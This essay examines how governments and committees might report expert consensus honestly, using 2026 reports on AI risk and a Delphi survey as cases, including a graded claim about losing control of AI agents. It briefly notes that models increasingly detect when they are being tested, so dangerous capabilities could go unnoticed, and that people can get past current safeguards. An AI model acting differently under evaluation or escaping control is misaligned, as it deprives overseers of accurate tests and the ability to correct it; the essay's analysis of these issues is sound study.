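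Experts still only advise, because giving them the decision would replace democracy with technocracy. A government may overrule even a strong consensus if it admits it is doing so, but it may not "ignore, distort or deny" what the experts told it, as Mbeki did over AZT. If the evidence is contested, it may risk backing one side but must acknowledge the other.

The same rule would let a government leave AI unregulated for the sake of economic growth even if every specialist had warned against it, but the government could not say that specialists were unworried by the danger. A government that wanted to ban advanced AI also could not say that scientists agree it will kill everyone.

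In *Common Sense Keeps Breaking Through*, a review of the 2017 book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi objects to defending science without claiming that it works. A believer in oracles could say just as firmly that consulting the gods is self-evidently better than not doing so. Shalizi thinks the better reason to prefer observation is that it is usually more reliable. This is persuasive, since people who ask about AI takeover want to know whether the danger is real. But the rule applies whatever the reason for listening to experts, because a minister who says they agree when they don't is misleading voters.

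### The Owls

Collins and Evans call their proposed committee the Owls, a name from their classification of scientists as birds. Most members would be social scientists who study how science works, and the rest would be scientists interested in the social side of their profession. They would look at the research and at how researchers treat it, including which papers specialists ignore and whether a dissenter has any support in the field. Then they would report what the experts agree on and how strongly, without recommending any policy.

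Evans (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, explains why telling the public how far experts agree takes special skill. The level of agreement depends on how a claim is worded, since more experts will accept that two things occur together than that one causes the other. Most practical problems involve several fields, each of which may have its own consensus, and people without scientific qualifications may also know something relevant. If two professors both claim to speak for their field, an outsider can only rely on everyday judgements about whom to trust.

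Evans proposes that American judges hold a hearing on consensus before the trial. Expert witnesses would report what their community believes instead of giving their own opinions, and the judge would grade how strong the consensus is. There is a strong consensus that DNA can identify a person, so a jury would treat that as established. The consensus on fingerprints is only partial, because examiners consider the method reliable and academic critics say nobody has proved that it is. The judge would tell the jury who holds which view.

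Scientists are not always good judges of consensus in their own field. Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, say that few scientists understand the social subtleties of their profession. Some highly qualified people keep their university posts long after colleagues have stopped taking their ideas seriously, and others corruptly invent controversies. A committee of only eminent scientists could fail to recognise such cases.

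### Three reports on AI

No government seems to have appointed Owls for AI, but three publications from 2026 do part of their job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the second in a series that governments requested at the Bletchley Park summit. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), set up by the United Nations, published a preliminary report in July. The third publication is a Delphi study of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

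| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | Over 30 countries and international bodies nominated the advisers; Yoshua Bengio leads the writers | The General Assembly appointed 40 people | The researchers invited some; others were referred or volunteered |
| Fields | Mostly AI research and AI policy, with some economics and other social science | AI research, applied AI, policy and ethics, with a journalist as co-chair | AI research, policy, risk management and ethics |
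| How it records disagreement | Describes uncertainty in words; no contributor has to agree with all of it | Members agree broadly and need not endorse every point | Publishes the spread of answers and the reasons |
| Does it grade agreement? | Not in its summary | Not in its summary | Yes, on who is vulnerable and who is responsible |
| Does it keep to facts? | Mostly | Mostly, with some calls for investment | No, it argues for regulation |

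The UN panel has the broadest political backing. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* says its members came from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, argues that such a body needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility. Having members from every region helps with legitimacy, but the governments' vote can't show that the forty members include the right specialists for a question about AI control.

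Both expert bodies also differ from the Owls because their members review research and settle on a text, which shows what a group of experts could accept together. The Owls would instead report how far a whole field agrees, including people who would not have signed the text.

The three groups also overlap. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the report. Six of the report's writers co-wrote the Delphi study, so agreement among the three would not be fully independent. Bengio also has a well-known position on AI takeover. Nothing suggests that he misreports his opponents, but Collins and Evans would give the job of counting supporters to someone who was not leading one side.

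The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. The UN panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy, but the panel's summary says that achieving AI's benefits safely requires "dedicated investments and policies" for fair access. Few people would object to that, but it is a political judgement about how to spend money.

### What 272 experts agreed on

Participants in the Delphi study needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited 826 people they had found or other participants had suggested, and 163 took part. Another 109 joined through a public form or professional networks, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent were from Europe or North America.

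The study's three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them. For most questions they rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

For each risk, every expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would carry on as before, and again assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards. These are the average chances they gave to a catastrophe from five of the risks:

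| Risk | Carrying on as before | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

An average doesn't show how far experts agree. The 17 per cent for misaligned AI could come from a panel in which everyone said 17, or from one in which a fifth said 65 and the rest said 5. The researchers report that experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe is, and that misalignment was among the risks they disagreed about most. Anyone who says "experts put the chance at 17 per cent" is therefore reporting an average the researchers calculated, which few of the experts may have believed.

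The study did measure agreement on two other questions, who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. Experts answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers called it a consensus if more than 60 per cent chose the median answer and at least 90 per cent were within one point of it. For example, if 61 out of 100 experts called developers "highly responsible", 10 said "primarily", 20 said "moderately" and 9 chose something lower, that would count as a consensus. Neither of the other two reports has anything like this strict, public rule in its summary. Experts reached consensus on 81 per cent of the ratings where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 per cent of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". For most risks they also agreed that developers of general-purpose AI bear a high responsibility.

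Responsibility is partly a political question, however, and the researchers call the disagreement about it largely normative. This means they graded agreement on who ought to act, but not on how likely a catastrophe is. They explain that a standard threshold doesn't suit answers spread across five levels. That is reasonable, but the data are public, and someone could still count how many experts put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI above 10 per cent. The researchers end by calling for "urgent, concrete action", which the Owls would not have done, and their suggestions include regulation, liability and mandatory insurance.

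### Grading a claim about loss of control

In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on an incident at OpenAI. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A government could ask the Owls to grade the claim that developers' current methods would fail to control much more capable AI agents.

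The people whose agreement counts are those who train AI agents and study their aims, those who test agents for dangerous behaviour, and the computer security specialists who know how to contain them. A chief executive would not count, and neither would a machine learning researcher who has never worked on the problem. The committee could defend a statement like this:

> As of December 2026, specialists who train, test or contain AI agents have reached a partial consensus. They largely accept that nobody has shown today's methods would control much more capable agents. Many expect the methods to fail, while others think nobody can know until such agents exist. There is no consensus on whether developers will find better methods in time, or on how likely people are to lose control.

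The evidence for this wording is decent but indirect. The forty members of the UN panel broadly agreed that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. The Delphi experts were divided over catastrophe from misaligned AI, and machine learning academics in Field's survey were lukewarm about the idea that people can always turn AI off. None of these sources contains answers to this exact question from exactly the right specialists, so a real committee would have to interview those specialists.

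Adding alignment theorists would probably raise the grade. Suppose 60 of 100 specialists who work with current agents accept the claim, and so do 36 of 40 theorists. Pooling the two groups raises the share from 60 to 69 per cent (96 out of 140), although nobody has changed their mind. If the committee called anything above two-thirds a strong consensus, the claim would move up a grade because of who was counted. It would be more honest to report a partial consensus among the specialists and a strong one among the theorists, and to add that the theorists are experts in the arguments.

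Based on red-teamers' evidence, the committee could add to its statement a strong consensus that skilled people can get past many of today's safeguards. The grade for the original claim would stay the same, because a safeguard's failure against a human attacker doesn't show that an agent would escape control by itself.

### Objections to the Owls

These figures also support the most obvious objection, that the choice of experts determines much of the answer. Caudill and colleagues quote a lawyer who asks whether cardiologists or epidemiologists should judge a claim about a drug and heart attacks, and who predicts endless litigation over the question. Caudill and colleagues reply that arguing about which community is relevant is no more endless than arguing about the science, and that any finding of consensus must stay open to challenge. Publishing a separate grade for each community would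 also help, because readers could see what difference the choice made.

Separate grades would not satisfy Jasanoff or Wynne, who would ask who set the question. The UN panel, for example, defines AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that this definition leaves out the people who build the systems, and that policies based on the report will repeat the omission. Salvaggio admits that the report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, so the omission is less serious than the article's title suggests. Even so, the Owls could publish their questions and definitions for comment before grading the answers, so that people could at least object in time.

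A young field may have no consensus to report. Collins and Evans would say that this is worth reporting, because it stops politicians on either side from claiming that the experts support them. But people who oppose regulation may treat the lack of consensus as evidence that there is no danger. The UN panel's September brief guards against this by saying that it does not predict severe loss of control, and that the uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The Owls would also need a better way of recognising fringe science. Collins and Evans say that fringe scientists value originality far more than working within a shared framework, so even their own meetings have little coherence. That could describe any field too new to have a framework, so alignment theory might be classed as fringe just because it is new.

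Consensus may also lag behind events. The Delphi experts gave their last answers in November 2025, and the study came out in June 2026. The UN panel's next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, though the panel publishes short briefs in between. Edward Cheng, the law professor whose proposal Evans was answering, accepts that courts would sometimes miss a maverick who was right. He argues that such cases are rare and that courts can't spot them anyway. This argument is good for most of science but weaker for AI, where the specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament, as a group, underestimated progress. A committee could limit the damage by dating every grade and naming the results that would change it.

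Shalizi likes the idea of the Owls and suggests pairing every report from the US National Academy with one from the Owls. But he doubts that anyone can cleanly separate judging a controversy from judging the science. He is probably right, because distinguishing a crank from a neglected dissenter requires some judgment of the dissenter's argument. That is a good reason to have scientists on the committee. Shields, in *Do Democracies Need KnOWLedge?*, argues that the Owls would not be enough in a "post-truth" era. Collins and Evans accept something close to this, since they say democracy lasts only if citizens hold governments to account for breaking its rules.

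### Checking what people say the experts said

Expert opinion can quickly be misreported. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that when the UN panel's report came out in July, Bengio said science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. The Jerusalem Post ran the story under the headline *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. Bengio was describing the limits of what science can guarantee, but the headline presents science as what AI might harm. Readers could also easily mistake Bengio's own sentence for a prediction, though an expert can say that nobody can guarantee safety and still think a catastrophe unlikely.

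Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister and member of parliament, wrote one of the forewords to the International AI Safety Report. He says the report highlights "practical approaches" to reducing high-impact failures, including model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The report discusses these, but it also says that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often detect when they are being tested, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. Someone who read only the foreword could think experts were more confident in evaluations than they are.

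Vaishnaw mentions immature risk management and "significant evidence gaps", so he doesn't deny or hide the experts' doubts in general. He also says the report reviews the concentration of power, though no section is specifically about that. He then calls responsible openness and fair access to computing power essential. Elective modernism allows this, because he presents it as his own view of what India and poorer countries need. This would be clearer still if governments published their priorities separately from the scientists' report.

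The foreword mostly follows the rule, but it misleadingly omits one fact, that evaluations are becoming less reliable. Vaishnaw could have added this and still recommended evaluations.
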